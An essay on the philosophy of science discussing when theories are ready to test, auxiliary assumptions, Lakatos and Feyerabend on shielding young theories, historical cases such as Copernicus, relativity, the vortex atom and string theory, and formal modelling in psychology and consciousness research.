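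Researchers also need to know how the concepts affect each other. A diagram with an arrow from teenagers' screen time to their well-being doesn't show what should happen when someone cuts screen time, or whether the connection should disappear once a researcher controls for a third factor. Without these details, nobody can tell which findings would contradict the diagram. If the theory also doesn't specify where it applies, its supporters can blame a failed replication on a "hidden moderator", a difference between the two studies that isn't part of the theory.

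Even with all this in place, an experiment's auxiliary assumptions can be wrong. To test whether feeling excluded makes people more sensitive to pain, experimenters have to make them feel excluded without affecting their pain sensitivity in some other way. Scheel and colleagues conclude that forcing researchers to test hypotheses before they have a sound derivation chain is counterproductive. They would rather researchers find its weakest link and work on that first, for example by observing more, running pilot studies or writing the theory as a formal model.

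Their evidence is mostly examples, along with their experience of colleagues who couldn't turn their predictions into statistics. They don't compare fields that tested early with fields that waited. Later work mostly supports the diagnosis. *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes*, a review of psychology's reforms, repeats the point that many researchers may not be ready to test hypotheses. *Zooming in on what counts as core and auxiliary* examines theories of how people recognise things they have just seen. It finds that confusing auxiliary assumptions with central ones can lead researchers to reject a model wrongly, and that this can affect a whole field for a long time. If so, testing too early can do more harm than wasting time on an uninformative study.

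### What an early failure can still teach

One objection to waiting is that researchers often discover a weak link only when a study goes wrong. Scheel and colleagues themselves give an example. Researchers in rural Bangladesh tried a standard procedure for measuring how people's willingness to give things up for others varies with the closeness of the relationship. The procedure confused participants, partly because it relied on their finding it natural for amounts to increase from left to right along a scale. The researchers would probably not have discovered this problem just by thinking more about generosity.

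Scheel and colleagues count pilot studies like this as preparation, so they agree with their critics that researchers should collect data early. The two sides disagree about whether a failure at this stage should count against the theory. In the example with numbers, it should count a little immediately and may count for much more later. If the researcher in the last row, whose belief has dropped to 0.42, learns that the auxiliary assumptions held in that experiment, belief should fall to 0.09. If the researcher learns that they didn't hold, belief should return to 0.5. An early failure is therefore worth recording even if nobody can interpret it yet, provided someone can check the assumptions afterwards.

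Repeating a study may not check the assumptions behind it. *What is an informative replication?* (Uygun-Tunc, 2026) discusses "ego depletion", the idea that self-control draws on a limited resource. Large preregistered replications failed to find the effect. The failures alone couldn't show whether the original findings were false positives, the studies were too small, or the methods psychologists used to produce and measure depletion were flawed.

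Repeated successes can be just as misleading. In 1903 the physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, N-rays, and many other French researchers confirmed it. They all detected the rays by judging the brightness of a dimly lit thread by eye. The American physicist Robert Wood secretly removed an essential prism from the demonstration, and the observers still reported N-rays. Wood succeeded because he tested the one assumption that all the confirmations shared, that observers could judge the brightness reliably. Uygun-Tunc recommends designing replications this way, by deciding in advance which auxiliary assumption each one will test.

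Auxiliary assumptions are easier to test in some fields than in others. *Empirical Precision and Theoretical Depth Across the Sciences* (2026) points out that modern particle physics relies on millions of them, far more than any study in the social sciences, and still gets precise results. Physicists can often take an apparatus apart and test each piece. A hundred independent assumptions that are each 99.9% likely to be true have about a 90% chance of all being true, compared with about 33% for five that are each 80% likely. Social scientists who analyse existing data have less chance to test their assumptions one by one.

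The case for waiting to test a theory is weaker where researchers can check their assumptions separately, because they can soon make sense of an early failure. Some psychological measures are easy to improve. In a famous experiment, people supposedly walked more slowly after reading words associated with old age. The original experimenters timed them with handheld stopwatches, and a later team used sensors, a change hardly anyone would object to. Nearly every test of a theory of consciousness has to assume that people's reports reveal what they experience, which is much harder to check.

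### Unready or evasive?

The other objection is that researchers could put off testing any theory forever by saying they aren't ready. Scheel and colleagues describe what good concepts and measures look like, but leave each research community to decide when its own are good enough, and a community that likes its theory may never do so.

Another proposal is that researchers should first establish that a phenomenon exists and then test theories that explain it. Rubin suggests that this approach may owe something to a mixture of verification and falsification that replaced Popper's reliance on falsification alone. Following this order doesn't avoid the problem, because establishing a phenomenon also requires auxiliary assumptions. Blondlot's colleagues mistakenly thought they had established that N-rays exist.

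If a theory really isn't ready to be tested, its supporters should be able to say which part is weak and what would fix it. The researchers who study *kama muta*, the emotion English speakers describe as being moved or touched, are a good example. They think it arises when a close relationship suddenly becomes salient to someone. According to Scheel and colleagues, they have a tested questionnaire for the emotion but don't yet have a reliable way to vary how salient a relationship feels. An outsider could check next year whether they have closed that gap, which wouldn't be possible if they had said only that the theory was still developing.

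It also matters when supporters first mention their doubts. *The need to consider auxiliary assumptions in preregistration practices* argues for including these assumptions in a preregistration. A supporter who writes beforehand that a questionnaire may not work with children is more credible than one who says so only after the study fails, who might be right but might also be looking for an excuse. The second supporter can still regain some credibility by testing the questionnaire separately. Le Verrier was wrong about Vulcan, but other astronomers could test his proposal by looking for the planet.

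Perhaps the clearest sign of evasion is that supporters dismiss failures because the measure is crude, but cite successes that depend on the same measure. This is evasive even if each of their complaints is reasonable, because a measure too crude for a failure to count against the theory is also too crude for a success to support it, as the table shows. An outsider can check for this by comparing how supporters write about failures and successes, without understanding the theory very well.

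Revisions are harder to judge. In *Appraising and Amending Theories*, the blogger ohexel (2025) summarises another paper by Meehl, who argues that a theory is worth rescuing if it has already made precise and unexpected predictions. An unfinished theory usually has no such record, but outsiders can still ask whether the revised version rules anything out. The *kama muta* researchers originally thought the emotion arose when a close relationship suddenly intensified. They then found that people also seemed to feel it when alone and listening to certain music, so they changed "intensified" to "became salient". They were responding to evidence, and their new account may be more accurate. But almost anything might remind someone of a person they love, and Scheel and colleagues say that the concept of increased salience may need more work. Until the researchers define it, nobody can tell whether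 the new version is more accurate or only harder to refute.

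## How long may a young theory be shielded from failed tests?

Because a single revision is hard to judge, Lakatos advised looking at a series of them. If supporters of one programme keep explaining failures away while supporters of another keep making discoveries, the difference should eventually become clear. This gives a young theory time to recover from failed tests, but someone still has to decide how much time to allow.

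### Judging a series of theories

Lakatos thought failed predictions can't separate bad science from good, because even the best theories have had known failures from the start. *The methodology of scientific research programmes* (Lakatos, 1978) gives the example of Newton's theory of gravitation, which couldn't properly account for the moon's motion when Newton published it. When supporters respond to a failure by changing an auxiliary assumption, Lakatos judges the change by the new predictions it makes. A revision is theoretically progressive if it predicts something unexpected that the old theory didn't, and empirically progressive if observations confirm some of those predictions. A programme is progressive if its revisions meet both conditions, and degenerating if they don't.

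The search for the ether shows how a revision can fall short. Nineteenth-century physicists thought light travelled through this medium. If the earth moved through it too, as Augustin-Jean Fresnel's theory implied, instruments on earth should detect an "ether wind". Albert Michelson looked for the wind in 1881 and found none, but Hendrik Lorentz showed that Fresnel's theory predicted only half the effect Michelson had calculated. Michelson and Edward Morley tried again in 1887 and still found no wind.

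Lorentz then proposed that objects moving through the ether change their dimensions by just enough to hide the effect of the ether wind. He admitted that he couldn't test this, because nobody understood the forces between molecules. His revision removed the contradiction but predicted nothing new. George FitzGerald had independently proposed a version that did make new predictions, and experimenters soon refuted them. In Lakatos's terms, FitzGerald's version was theoretically progressive but not empirically progressive, while the revision that led to the discovery of Neptune was both.

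Lakatos wanted people to treat new programmes leniently, because they may need decades to produce their first real successes. The kinetic theory of heat, which holds that heat is the motion of molecules, seemed for decades to lag behind a rival that didn't mention molecules. It overtook the rival in 1905, when Einstein and Marian Smoluchowski used it to explain Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny grains in a liquid. Until then, much of it had looked like a speculative way to redescribe familiar facts. Lakatos suggests deciding whether to protect a new programme from a powerful rival by imagining that the rival didn't exist. If the new programme would then count as progressive, people shouldn't abandon it merely because it hasn't caught up.

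Lakatos was lenient mostly about when successes had to arrive. He didn't demand progress at every step, but he accepted a series of theories as scientific only if it was at least theoretically progressive. He also expected supporters to have a plan for improving their early, simplified theories, and he gave them little credit for successes that came from unrelated patches. They could wait for a confirmation, but meanwhile they should follow the plan and make new predictions. Some researchers now interpret experiments on consciousness in the same way.

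### "Why not wait a little longer?"

Lakatos's friend Paul Feyerabend thought this leniency undermined the whole proposal. He argued that a programme that seems to be degenerating may be at the beginning of a long advance, so Lakatos's standards have practical force only if they include a time limit. But Lakatos's own objection to instant refutation would apply to any limit. Feyerabend asks in *Consolations for the Specialist*, "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?" He concluded that without a limit, the standards are a "verbal ornament".

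Lakatos replied that Feyerabend had confused judging a programme with telling people what to do about it. A scientist may rationally keep working on a degenerating programme, even after a rival has overtaken it, provided they don't deny its poor record. He compared this to playing a risky game, which is rational as long as the players don't deceive themselves about the risk. This is close to the distinction between pursuing a theory and accepting it.

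But Lakatos thought that journal editors should generally refuse papers from people who stick to a degenerating programme, and that research foundations should refuse them money. They would mostly have to continue in private. This gives the standards practical consequences again, but it also revives Feyerabend's objection, since a programme that would have recovered may not do so without money or readers.

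Abandoning a programme because it seems to be degenerating can be a mistake, as one of Lakatos's own examples shows. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), Peter Urbach argued in 1974, with Lakatos's encouragement, that the programme attributing group differences in IQ scores to environment was degenerating compared with its hereditarian rival. Thirteen years later, James Flynn showed that scores had risen enormously between generations of the same populations, which heredity couldn't explain. A foundation that followed Lakatos's advice in 1974 might have stopped funding the programme that was about to move ahead. The entry, last revised in June 2026, still describes Feyerabend's dilemma as an open problem.

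Feyerabend argued for keeping refuted theories because they can improve and because experimenters make mistakes that can take years to find. He noted that physicists needed about 25 years to account for the discrepant results Dayton Miller got when he repeated the Michelson-Morley experiment. The sciences on which a test relies may also lag behind the theory. Testing Copernicus's astronomy, for example, required assumptions about the atmosphere, moving bodies and how people see through telescopes, and nobody could expect all of these to improve at the same time as astronomy.

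But if supporters may ignore contrary facts, something else has to dislodge a bad theory. Feyerabend thought rival theories could do this, so he wanted scientists to develop several at once. Brownian motion conflicted with the older theory of heat, but he argued that physicists couldn't use it as a direct refutation until they had the kinetic theory. If they had dropped the kinetic theory while it lagged behind the older one, they might never have recognised that Brownian motion was evidence against the older theory. This is a good reason for somebody to keep developing an unsuccessful theory, though it doesn't show which ones deserve the effort.

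### Waiting for better measurements

Einstein's special theory of relativity failed a test almost as soon as he published it. From 1901 Walter Kaufmann measured how electric and magnetic fields deflect beta rays, or fast-moving electrons. Several theories implied that electrons resist deflection more as they speed up, but by different amounts. According to the Einstein Papers Project, which publishes Einstein's writings with historians' notes, Kaufmann declared in 1905 that his latest data were incompatible with the theories of Lorentz and Einstein, which made identical predictions. He published a fuller account in 1906. A rival theory by Max Abraham fitted the data better, and Lorentz told the mathematician Henri Poincaré that he would have to give up his own hypothesis.

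Einstein neither gave up his theory nor dismissed Kaufmann's result. In a 1907 review he remarked that, given the difficulty of the experiment, someone might be inclined to call the agreement satisfactory. But he pointed out, as the Einstein Papers Project notes, that the deviations were systematic and well outside Kaufmann's margin of error. Max Planck had redone the calculations by another method and got the same answer. Einstein wrote that only a more diverse set of observations could decide whether there was an undiscovered source of error or the foundations of relativity were wrong. He still preferred relativity to Abraham's theory and others like it, which seemed improbable to him because their assumptions about the electron weren't part of any theory that covered a wider range of phenomena.

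While he waited, Einstein suggested a different test, using cathode rays, and began extending relativity to gravitation. Hentschel, in *Einstein's Attitude Towards Experiments*, shows that Einstein was often impatient to see such tests done, contrary to the legend that he knew the answers beforehand.

In September 1908 the physicist Alfred Bucherer, who had proposed a rival theory of the electron, wrote to Einstein that new measurements had proved relativity right. Bucherer (1908) was surprised, because he had still trusted Kaufmann's measurements when he started. But other physicists seriously questioned his results, and further experiments were inconclusive. According to the Einstein Papers Project, almost a decade passed before there were generally accepted data. These supported relativity, so Einstein's patience was rewarded, but most of his colleagues had not waited for them before judging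 the theory. Arguments over how to interpret the earlier experiments had kept those experiments from playing a decisive part in physicists' judgements.

Supporters of Copernicus waited much longer. In 1543, Copernicus published his theory that the earth goes round the sun. If he was right, the nearest stars should appear to shift slightly against more distant ones over the year, an effect called stellar parallax. Astronomers looked for it and found nothing. Copernicans replied that the stars were too far away for anyone to see the shift.

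That reply implied that bright stars were enormous. The Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe could measure angles to about one arcminute, a sixtieth of a degree. If the shift was smaller than this, the earth's whole orbit would look less than one arcminute wide from a star. But bright stars seemed to be at least that wide from the earth, so each of them would have to be bigger than the earth's orbit. Brahe found this absurd. His objection was strong at the time, because nobody knew that the apparent width of a star is an illusion, produced by the eye and later also by the telescope. The objection depended on optics that astronomers didn't yet understand, much as Feyerabend describes.

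The Copernicans also made progress in the meantime. Johannes Kepler replaced their circular orbits with ellipses, which fitted the planets' motions much better. In 1610 Galileo saw Venus go through phases like the moon's. Lakatos counts this as a success for Copernicus's programme because its supporters had predicted the phases. Newton then explained the orbits. In the 1720s James Bradley looked for parallax and discovered a different yearly shift in the stars' positions, of about 20 arcseconds, which results from the earth's motion and the finite speed of light.

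Friedrich Bessel measured a star's parallax in 1838, 295 years after Copernicus published his theory. The star shifted by about 0.6 arcseconds from one side of the earth's orbit to the other, roughly a hundredth of the smallest shift Brahe could have detected. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, astronomers had by then long regarded the theory as established. They were therefore not supporting a failing theory for all of those 295 years. Supporting it was a gamble mainly in the first few decades, before the telescope, when Copernicans had little evidence that Brahe was bound to accept.

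### Waiting for the mathematics

The vortex theory of the atom had a more promising start than either. In 1858 the German physicist Hermann von Helmholtz proved that whirling rings in a frictionless fluid would last forever. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, saw a demonstration in which smoke rings bounced off each other and quivered, and in 1867 he proposed that atoms were vortex rings in the ether. His proposal seemed to explain why atoms were permanent (the rings lasted forever), why they gave off light at particular wavelengths (the rings vibrated), and why the elements differed (a ring could be knotted in different ways).

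In 1875 James Clerk Maxwell wrote in the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* that the vortex ring met more of the requirements than any other atom yet imagined. He particularly liked that Thomson couldn't add new forces to make it fit, because everything had to follow from the motion of the fluid. He also warned that the mathematics was enormously difficult.

For about two decades, supporters worked on the mathematics. Peter Guthrie Tait, who had given the smoke-ring demonstration, drew up tables of knots in the hope of classifying the elements. J. J. Thomson, no relation to William, won a Cambridge prize for an essay, published in 1883, in which he tried to explain chemical bonds with linked rings. But the theory gave no satisfactory account of gravity. It also had trouble with heat, since a vortex ring grows larger and slower when it gains energy, while the atoms of a gas move faster when heated.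 Most seriously, nobody could prove that a vortex ring, let alone a knotted one, would hold together when disturbed.

No experiment refuted the vortex atom. William Thomson lost confidence in it in the late 1880s and eventually concluded that the rings were unstable. Other physicists gradually abandoned it, and after J. J. Thomson's discovery of the electron in 1897 they had a better basis for atomic models. Some of the work remained useful in mathematics, where Tait's tables became part of knot theory.

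Lakatos's criteria fit these three cases fairly well. Supporters of Copernicus and Einstein had other successes while they waited for one measurement to agree with their theory, whereas supporters of the vortex atom produced a lot of mathematics but no striking new prediction that anyone confirmed. But the criteria would have been much less useful in 1875, when the vortex atom was eight years old. Its supporters had a plan and knew which proof they needed, and Maxwell, the greatest theoretical physicist of the day, was impressed. Lakatos would surely have told them to continue, and Feyerabend's complaint is that Lakatos had no way to say when they should stop.

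### The theories people forget

People remember theories like those of Copernicus and Einstein because they turned out to be right, so these theories are poor evidence that patience usually succeeds. Suppose that, in some period, 100 theories fail an important test and 5 eventually recover. Textbooks describe all 5, because students still use them, but only 2 of the other 95. A reader who counts these cases will find that patience succeeded in 5 out of 7, or 71%, when the true figure was 5%. Unlike most abandoned theories, the vortex atom is still remembered, because it had famous supporters and useful mathematics.

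The record is also biased in the other direction, because some abandoned theories might have recovered if scientists had persisted, and abandoning them isn't recorded as a mistake. A fairer study would choose theories that were in trouble at a certain date, without regard to what happened later, and follow them all. Even that study would miss the successes that the abandoned theories might have had if scientists had kept working on them.

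Philosophers add their own bias when they choose and retell the cases. Lakatos wrote what he called "rational reconstructions" of history, which leave out whatever his theory of rationality can't explain, and he sometimes embellished the story. For example, he claimed that Edmond Halley calculated the return of his comet to the minute, but Halley actually expected it around the end of 1758 or early 1759. The comet did return after Halley's death, which was still a remarkable success for Newton's theory.

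Cases where a stubborn theorist was wrong are a useful check on these stories. Abraham never accepted relativity, although later measurements went against his own theory. He could have given much the same defence that Einstein gave in 1907, that experiments on fast electrons were difficult and that his theory was more natural than its rival. The two cases differed in what else each theory explained and in how each man's supporters fared over the following years. Someone in 1907 who had heard only that a brilliant physicist was standing by an elegant theory despite one bad result couldn't have known which of them to back.

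### String theory

String theory is the best-known current case. It describes the basic constituents of matter as tiny vibrating strings, and physicists have studied it since 1974 as a possible theory of gravity and all the other forces. Most of them expect the strings to be directly detectable only at energies around 10¹⁵ times higher than the Large Hadron Collider can reach. Many physicists hoped the collider would find the extra particles predicted by supersymmetry, an idea that string theorists rely on. It hasn't, but string theory doesn't require these particles to be light enough for the collider to produce, so the failure counts only weakly against it. Lakatos mentions in a footnote that some people might call a sheltered period like this "pre-scientific", and call it science retroactively if new facts emerge.

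The philosopher Richard Dawid thinks physicists can have good reasons to trust the theory before then. *String theory, Einstein, and the identity of physics* (2021) sets out the three arguments from his 2013 book, *String Theory and the Scientific Method*. First, physicists have looked hard for another consistent theory of all the forces and haven't found one. Second, string theory explains things nobody designed it to explain, such as the entropy of black holes, a measure of how many internal states they can have. Third, earlier theories that physicists trusted for similar reasons, such as the Standard Model of particle physics, later passed experimental tests. Dawid thinks the arguments are much stronger together than separately.

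His argument from the lack of alternatives works by changing how many rivals a physicist thinks exist. Suppose the physicist gives a 0.1 chance to there being very few possible theories that could do the job. If there are few, the one already found has a 0.5 chance of being right. If there are many, its chance is only 0.05. The physicist's overall belief in it is then 0.095. Now suppose a long search finds no alternative. The chance of that is 0.8 if there are few possible theories. If there are many and physicists are good at finding them, the chance might be 0.1, and belief in the theory rises to 0.26. If there are many and physicists are bad at finding them, the chance might be 0.6, and belief rises only to 0.11.

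The argument therefore needs evidence that physicists are good at finding alternatives, which the argument from past successes is meant to supply. It also needs a reasonable starting probability that few alternatives exist. According to *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* (2023), Dawid replied in 2020 that the starting probabilities he needs are plausible in a successful research field. That assumption is fair for particle physics in the 1970s, when physicists regularly used experiments to correct their theories, but it is harder to defend for a field where they have had little chance to do so.

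In "Defend the Integrity of Physics", published in *Nature* in December 2014, the cosmologist George Ellis and the astrophysicist Joe Silk argued that exempting a theory from experiment because it was elegant and explained a lot would damage science and its public standing. They cited attractive theories that had turned out to be wrong, such as the steady-state theory of the universe and an early attempt to unify three of the forces, and wanted a theory's supporters to name the evidence that would persuade them to abandon it. Part of their case doesn't apply to Dawid, since he doesn't claim that his arguments can replace experiments. Their examples do count against him, because a list of past successes leaves out such failures.

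The vortex atom belongs on the same list. It connected phenomena that nobody had expected to be related, and Maxwell preferred it to every other model of the atom proposed at the time. *String theory, Einstein, and the identity of physics* also describes general relativity as an awkward example of a past success. Evidence for Einstein's theory came quickly, since it accounted for Mercury's orbit in 1915, the year he completed it.

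Carlo Rovelli, who works on a rival theory called loop quantum gravity, denies that string theory lacks alternatives. In *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation*, Rovelli (2016) adds that any theory has no alternatives under suitable assumptions, which may be wrong. He allows that arguments like Dawid's help scientists appraise a theory provisionally, but denies that they can confirm it. *No alternative to proliferation* (2017) takes a similar view of unexpected explanations. Everyone agrees that they are a sign of promise, but a theory can have them for reasons other than its truth. For example, string theorists derived a formula for black hole entropy that other theorists had already reached by a different route in the 1970s. The agreement between the calculations is impressive, but nobody has measured the entropy of a black hole.

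These replies give string theorists good reasons to continue their work but much weaker reasons to believe the theory. Dawid wants stronger grounds for belief, and the dispute remains unsettled. The most interesting recent evidence comes from astronomy. In 2018 some string theorists conjectured that the theory doesn't allow dark energy, which drives the universe's accelerating expansion, to stay constant. In March 2025 the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument team, which surveys millions of galaxies, reported hints that dark energy has weakened over time. If the hints hold up, supporters will have something like the new fact Lakatos asked for. But other string theorists reject the conjecture, and nobody has derived it from the theory's basic principles. If dark energy turns out to be constant, supporters can drop the conjecture without giving up string theory.

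## What work makes a theory ready to test?

String theorists have a detailed theory but no instrument that can observe most of what it describes. Psychologists usually have the opposite problem, because they can easily run experiments but their theories are often too vague to predict a definite result. Borsboom, van der Maas and colleagues (2021), in *Theory Construction Methodology*, blame this partly on training. Psychologists learn to run statistical tests, but few would know how to begin modelling a mental process.

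One proposed method for building a theory has five steps. A theorist chooses the phenomena to explain, sketches an explanation in words, turns the sketch into a formal model, checks that the model reproduces the phenomena, and then judges the theory as a whole. Most theorists will have to repeat some of these steps. To test the theory in an experiment, researchers also need measures they can trust and some idea of where the theory applies.

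### Choosing what to explain

Borsboom and colleagues distinguish phenomena from data. One group's answers to an IQ test are data. A phenomenon is a pattern that recurs across data sets, such as people who do well on one kind of mental test tending to do well on the others. A theory should explain the pattern, because many details of any one data set are accidents. They advise theorists to pick patterns that are well established or even obvious, and to ask experimenters which ones can be trusted. As a warning, they mention a 1994 attempt to explain psychic abilities, even though there is no good evidence that such abilities exist.

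Van Rooij and Baggio (2021), in *Theory Before the Test*, think psychologists already have more effects than they can use. In the Stroop effect, for example, people are slow to name the colour of the ink when the word names a different colour. This finding is reliable, but it still needs an explanation and doesn't provide one. Van Rooij and Baggio compare building a theory out of accumulated effects to writing a novel by collecting sentences from random strings of letters. They would rather start from capacities, such as learning a language or planning a route, which psychologists can identify without a laboratory.

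They borrow an example about two machines that multiply. One uses repeated addition, so it takes twice as long to work out 24 × N as 12 × N. The other multiplies digit by digit, as children learn at school, so its time depends on the number of digits. Timing the machines would show which one used which method, but only someone who had already thought of both methods would know that the timings were worth collecting.

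### Concepts and measures

A useful concept must group things that belong together and separate them from everything else. Scheel and colleagues give "grit" as a doubtful case. Grit scores correlate so highly with scores for conscientiousness, a much older concept, that the two may be the same trait. If they are, a test that supports a theory about grit equally supports a theory about conscientiousness.

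Poor measures can also undermine a test. Psychologists often use questionnaires that nobody has validated, or write new ones for a single study. Even a questionnaire that measures the right trait can be too noisy. Suppose two traits have a correlation of 0.5, but only half the variation in each set of scores reflects real differences between people. The correlation between the scores will be about 0.5 × √(0.5 × 0.5), or 0.25, and a researcher will need more than four times as many participants to detect it as they would with noise-free measures.

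Researchers can't always finish defining a concept before they start measuring it. When two measures of a concept disagree, the concept may cover two different things, and researchers then have to return to the definition.

### Turning words into a model

In *How computational modeling can force theory building in psychological science*, Guest and Martin argue that psychologists should build computational models of their theories as well as their data. They show why with a pizza deal, an example that CoAx Lab has students imitate in its *Discussion questions*. Suppose a shop sells one 18-inch pizza for the same price as two 12-inch ones. The large pizza is more food, because the area of a circle depends on the square of its radius. It covers about 254 square inches, and the two smaller ones cover about 226 together. People who choose the two smaller pizzas because they sound like more food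 have relied on a theory about size without noticing it, and writing down the formula exposes the mistake.

A theory of the mind has many more places where a mistake like this can go unnoticed. Borsboom and colleagues describe an exercise from a course that two of them taught. Students learn that hallucinations and delusions often occur together, and that psychotic episodes tend to start suddenly. They might propose that each symptom strengthens the other until the process gets out of control. When stated in words, this seems to explain the sudden start.

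A small model with invented numbers shows that it doesn't. Suppose that each week a symptom keeps half its strength, gains an amount equal to the person's stress, and gains a fixed fraction of the other symptom's strength. To keep the arithmetic short, let both symptoms have the same strength, x. If the fraction is 0.3, then:

next week's x = 0.5x + 0.3x + stress

Under constant stress, x settles at five times the stress, so doubling the stress doubles the symptoms without any sudden change. If the fraction is 0.6, x grows by more than 10% every week and is over a hundred times larger within a year. The theory therefore implies either a gradual increase or symptoms that grow forever, and neither looks like a psychotic episode. Borsboom and colleagues say students run into the same problem when their simulations grow to infinity.

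The students have to give up the assumption that a symptom's influence is always proportional to its strength. Suppose instead that a symptom has no influence on the other until its strength passes 4, and then adds a fixed 1.5 a week. In a healthy person x now settles at twice the stress, and nothing dramatic happens until the stress passes 2. Then x climbs from about 4 to about 7, which gives the students their sudden start. The table shows where x settles, depending on whether an episode has already begun:

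| Stress | No episode so far | Episode already under way |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 (the episode ends) |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| 1.9 | 3.8 | 6.8 |
| 2.1 | 7.2 (an episode begins) | 7.2 |

The right-hand column shows that reducing the stress to 1.9, or even to 1, doesn't end the episode, because the symptoms now keep each other going. The stress has to fall below 0.5. Two people under the same stress could therefore be in very different states because of what happened to them months earlier. The students set out to explain how episodes start, and might well have assumed that removing the cause would end them.

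None of this is evidence about real patients. Replacing the sharp threshold with a gentler curve could shrink or remove the gap between starting and stopping. But the students now know that their theory depends on the shape of that curve, and they now have a reason to follow patients whose stress is falling.

### Does the model explain anything?

Van Dongen, van Bork and colleagues point out in *Productive Explanation* that it is often unclear whether a psychological theory explains the phenomenon it is supposed to explain. A model makes this easier to check, because the theorist can create an artificial world in which the theory is true and see whether the phenomenon appears.

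Han van der Maas and others did this for intelligence in 2006. The classic explanation for the positive correlations between people's scores on different mental tests is that one general ability contributes to all of them. Van der Maas's team borrowed an idea from ecology, where some species help each other's populations grow, and proposed that mental abilities help each other grow as a child develops. Their simulation, which used equations from population biology, produced the positive correlations without including a general ability. Reproducing other facts took several rounds of changes. For instance, the team had to adjust which abilities helped which to reproduce the way tests form clusters.

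The simulation showed that a general ability isn't the only possible explanation, but it didn't show that the new explanation is true. Borsboom and colleagues admit that the new theory uses a complicated network with many adjustable parameters to explain some simple facts. They still prefer to judge a theory by how much it explains and how simply, and treat successful prediction as only one of several virtues. That seems too generous to a model that was revised until it fitted, because the fit then provides little support. The theory's new predictions about how abilities develop over time are a better test, and later studies have begun to examine them.

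### Tests that need no data

Van Rooij and Baggio think a theorist can reject some theories before anyone collects data. They imagine an animal that visits several feeding sites and returns home. A natural theory is that the animal can find an order of visits in which the food it collects outweighs the effort of the journey. When they write this theory as a mathematical function, it is equivalent to the travelling-salesperson problem, which is known to be hard to compute.

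There are 120 possible orders for 5 sites and more than a trillion for 15. Some methods don't have to try every order, but every known method that always works still takes time that grows exponentially with the number of sites. An animal with an ordinary brain can't have the capacity as stated.

The theorist can keep the theory and add a restriction. Perhaps the animal can plan for only about five sites, or perhaps it can manage many sites as long as each holds plenty of food. Either restriction makes the problem manageable. The first predicts that the animal will start to fail when there are too many sites, and the second that it will fail when food is scarce. A reasonable alternative is that real animals use rules of thumb and sometimes get it wrong, but that is a different theory, and whoever proposes it would have to work out when the rule fails.

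This example also shows a good way to limit a theory's scope. The theorist commits to the limit beforehand, for a reason that doesn't depend on any particular result. A "hidden moderator" proposed after a failed replication meets neither condition.

### Taking theories of consciousness apart

In Monash Lens' *How does consciousness work?*, Tim Bayne recalls that he and Anil Seth listed 22 biological theories of consciousness in 2022, and that Robert Kuhn counted more than 200 theories of all kinds two years later. In *A construct-first approach to consciousness science*, Fazekas, Cleeremans and Overgaard (2023) suggest that researchers stop comparing whole theories for a while and first explain each theory's central concept in terms of simpler ones that refer to activity in the brain.

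They start with GNWT and Victor Lamme's local recurrence theory. According to Lamme's theory, feedback within the sensory areas is enough for consciousness, and broadcasting through GNWT's global workspace only makes the content available for reasoning and planning. Supporters of both theories explain them in terms of how strong a neural signal is, how long it lasts and how far the feedback spreads, even though the theories seem to be about different things. Lamme's supporters think intermediate levels of these are enough for consciousness, while GNWT's supporters think it takes high levels.

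Researchers can measure some of these quantities without first choosing a theory. For example, a signal's strength corresponds roughly to how fast neurons fire, and its stability to how long they keep firing. Fazekas and colleagues hope that experiments will reveal which combinations accompany conscious experience, and that new theories can then start from those combinations.

Something like this has already happened with working memory, the ability to hold information in mind for a short time. Theorists used it to explain what the global workspace is. Experimenters then found that people can hold information without attending to it, sometimes through brief changes in the connections between neurons, with no continuous firing. Supporters of GNWT now say the workspace contains only the items that someone is attending to and actively maintaining. The concept of working memory had seemed clear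 but covered several different processes, and separating them made the theory more definite.

The proposal has limits. Fazekas and colleagues also discuss a theory on which the brain has to redescribe its own representations before their content becomes conscious. It too refers to intermediate strength and stability, but it is unclear how those levels compare with the levels in the other two theories, which is a useful gap to have found. IIT fits less well, because its supporters think that the potential for interaction matters and that neurons needn't be active at all. A map based on the strength and duration of activity is therefore not quite neutral between theories. To find out which regions of the map accompany experience, researchers still need to know when somebody is having an experience.

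### The smallest conscious system

In *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, Albantakis (2025) recommends building the simplest system that meets a theory's conditions. This is similar to Muehlhauser's suggestion of explaining a theory to engineers, but the system can be tiny. Researchers who work on IIT, as Albantakis does, typically use three to six on-off units that follow fixed rules, so they can calculate exactly what the theory implies. In one such model, a silent neuron can contribute to experience if it has working connections to others, and experimenters are now testing that prediction.

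The same exercise raises a problem for supporters of GNWT. Two outlying neurons connected to a small workspace with feedback seem to satisfy the theory's functional conditions, but its supporters generally don't want to call such a network conscious. They could add a condition, such as a minimum size, but Albantakis thinks this is unscientific if the condition explains nothing and only removes an unwelcome result. A large workspace may also contain a smaller one, and the theory doesn't specify whether both would be conscious.

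Supporters of GNWT can fairly reply by restricting the theory to healthy adult humans, in whom broadcasting information across the brain might be enough for consciousness. Albantakis objects that the restricted theory does not explain the nature of consciousness or help with infants or machines. But a theory can be ready to test without doing either. The restriction becomes a problem only if supporters also use the theory to decide whether some other kind of system is conscious.

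Formal models can reveal missing pieces as well as unwelcome results. Manuel and Lenore Blum turned the workspace idea into a simple abstract computer, the Conscious Turing Machine. They expect its inner language, "Brainish", to account for much of the feeling of consciousness, but they have yet to work it out, and anyone who looks at the model can see that this part is unfinished.

IIT has a different gap, which is that its calculation can't be done for a system as large as a brain. The calculation has to cover every state of the system, every group of units within it and every way of dividing them. Six on-off units have 64 possible states, but 300 have more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Supporters therefore have to argue from tiny networks to brains, which adds a link to the derivation chain. A toy model can show that a theory is incoherent, or that its supporters don't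 accept what follows from it. It can't show that the theory is true, because a network of six logic gates can't report whether it feels anything.

### What if experience isn't a stream?

All this work assumes that researchers know what they are trying to explain. In *Revisiting the neural correlates of consciousness* (The Transmitter, 2026), the philosopher Francis Fallon and the psychologist Michael Pitts question that. They trace the field's current impasse to the assumption that waking life is a continuous stream of conscious representations, and suggest that experience may be more like ragtime, with offbeat notes and uneven rhythms.

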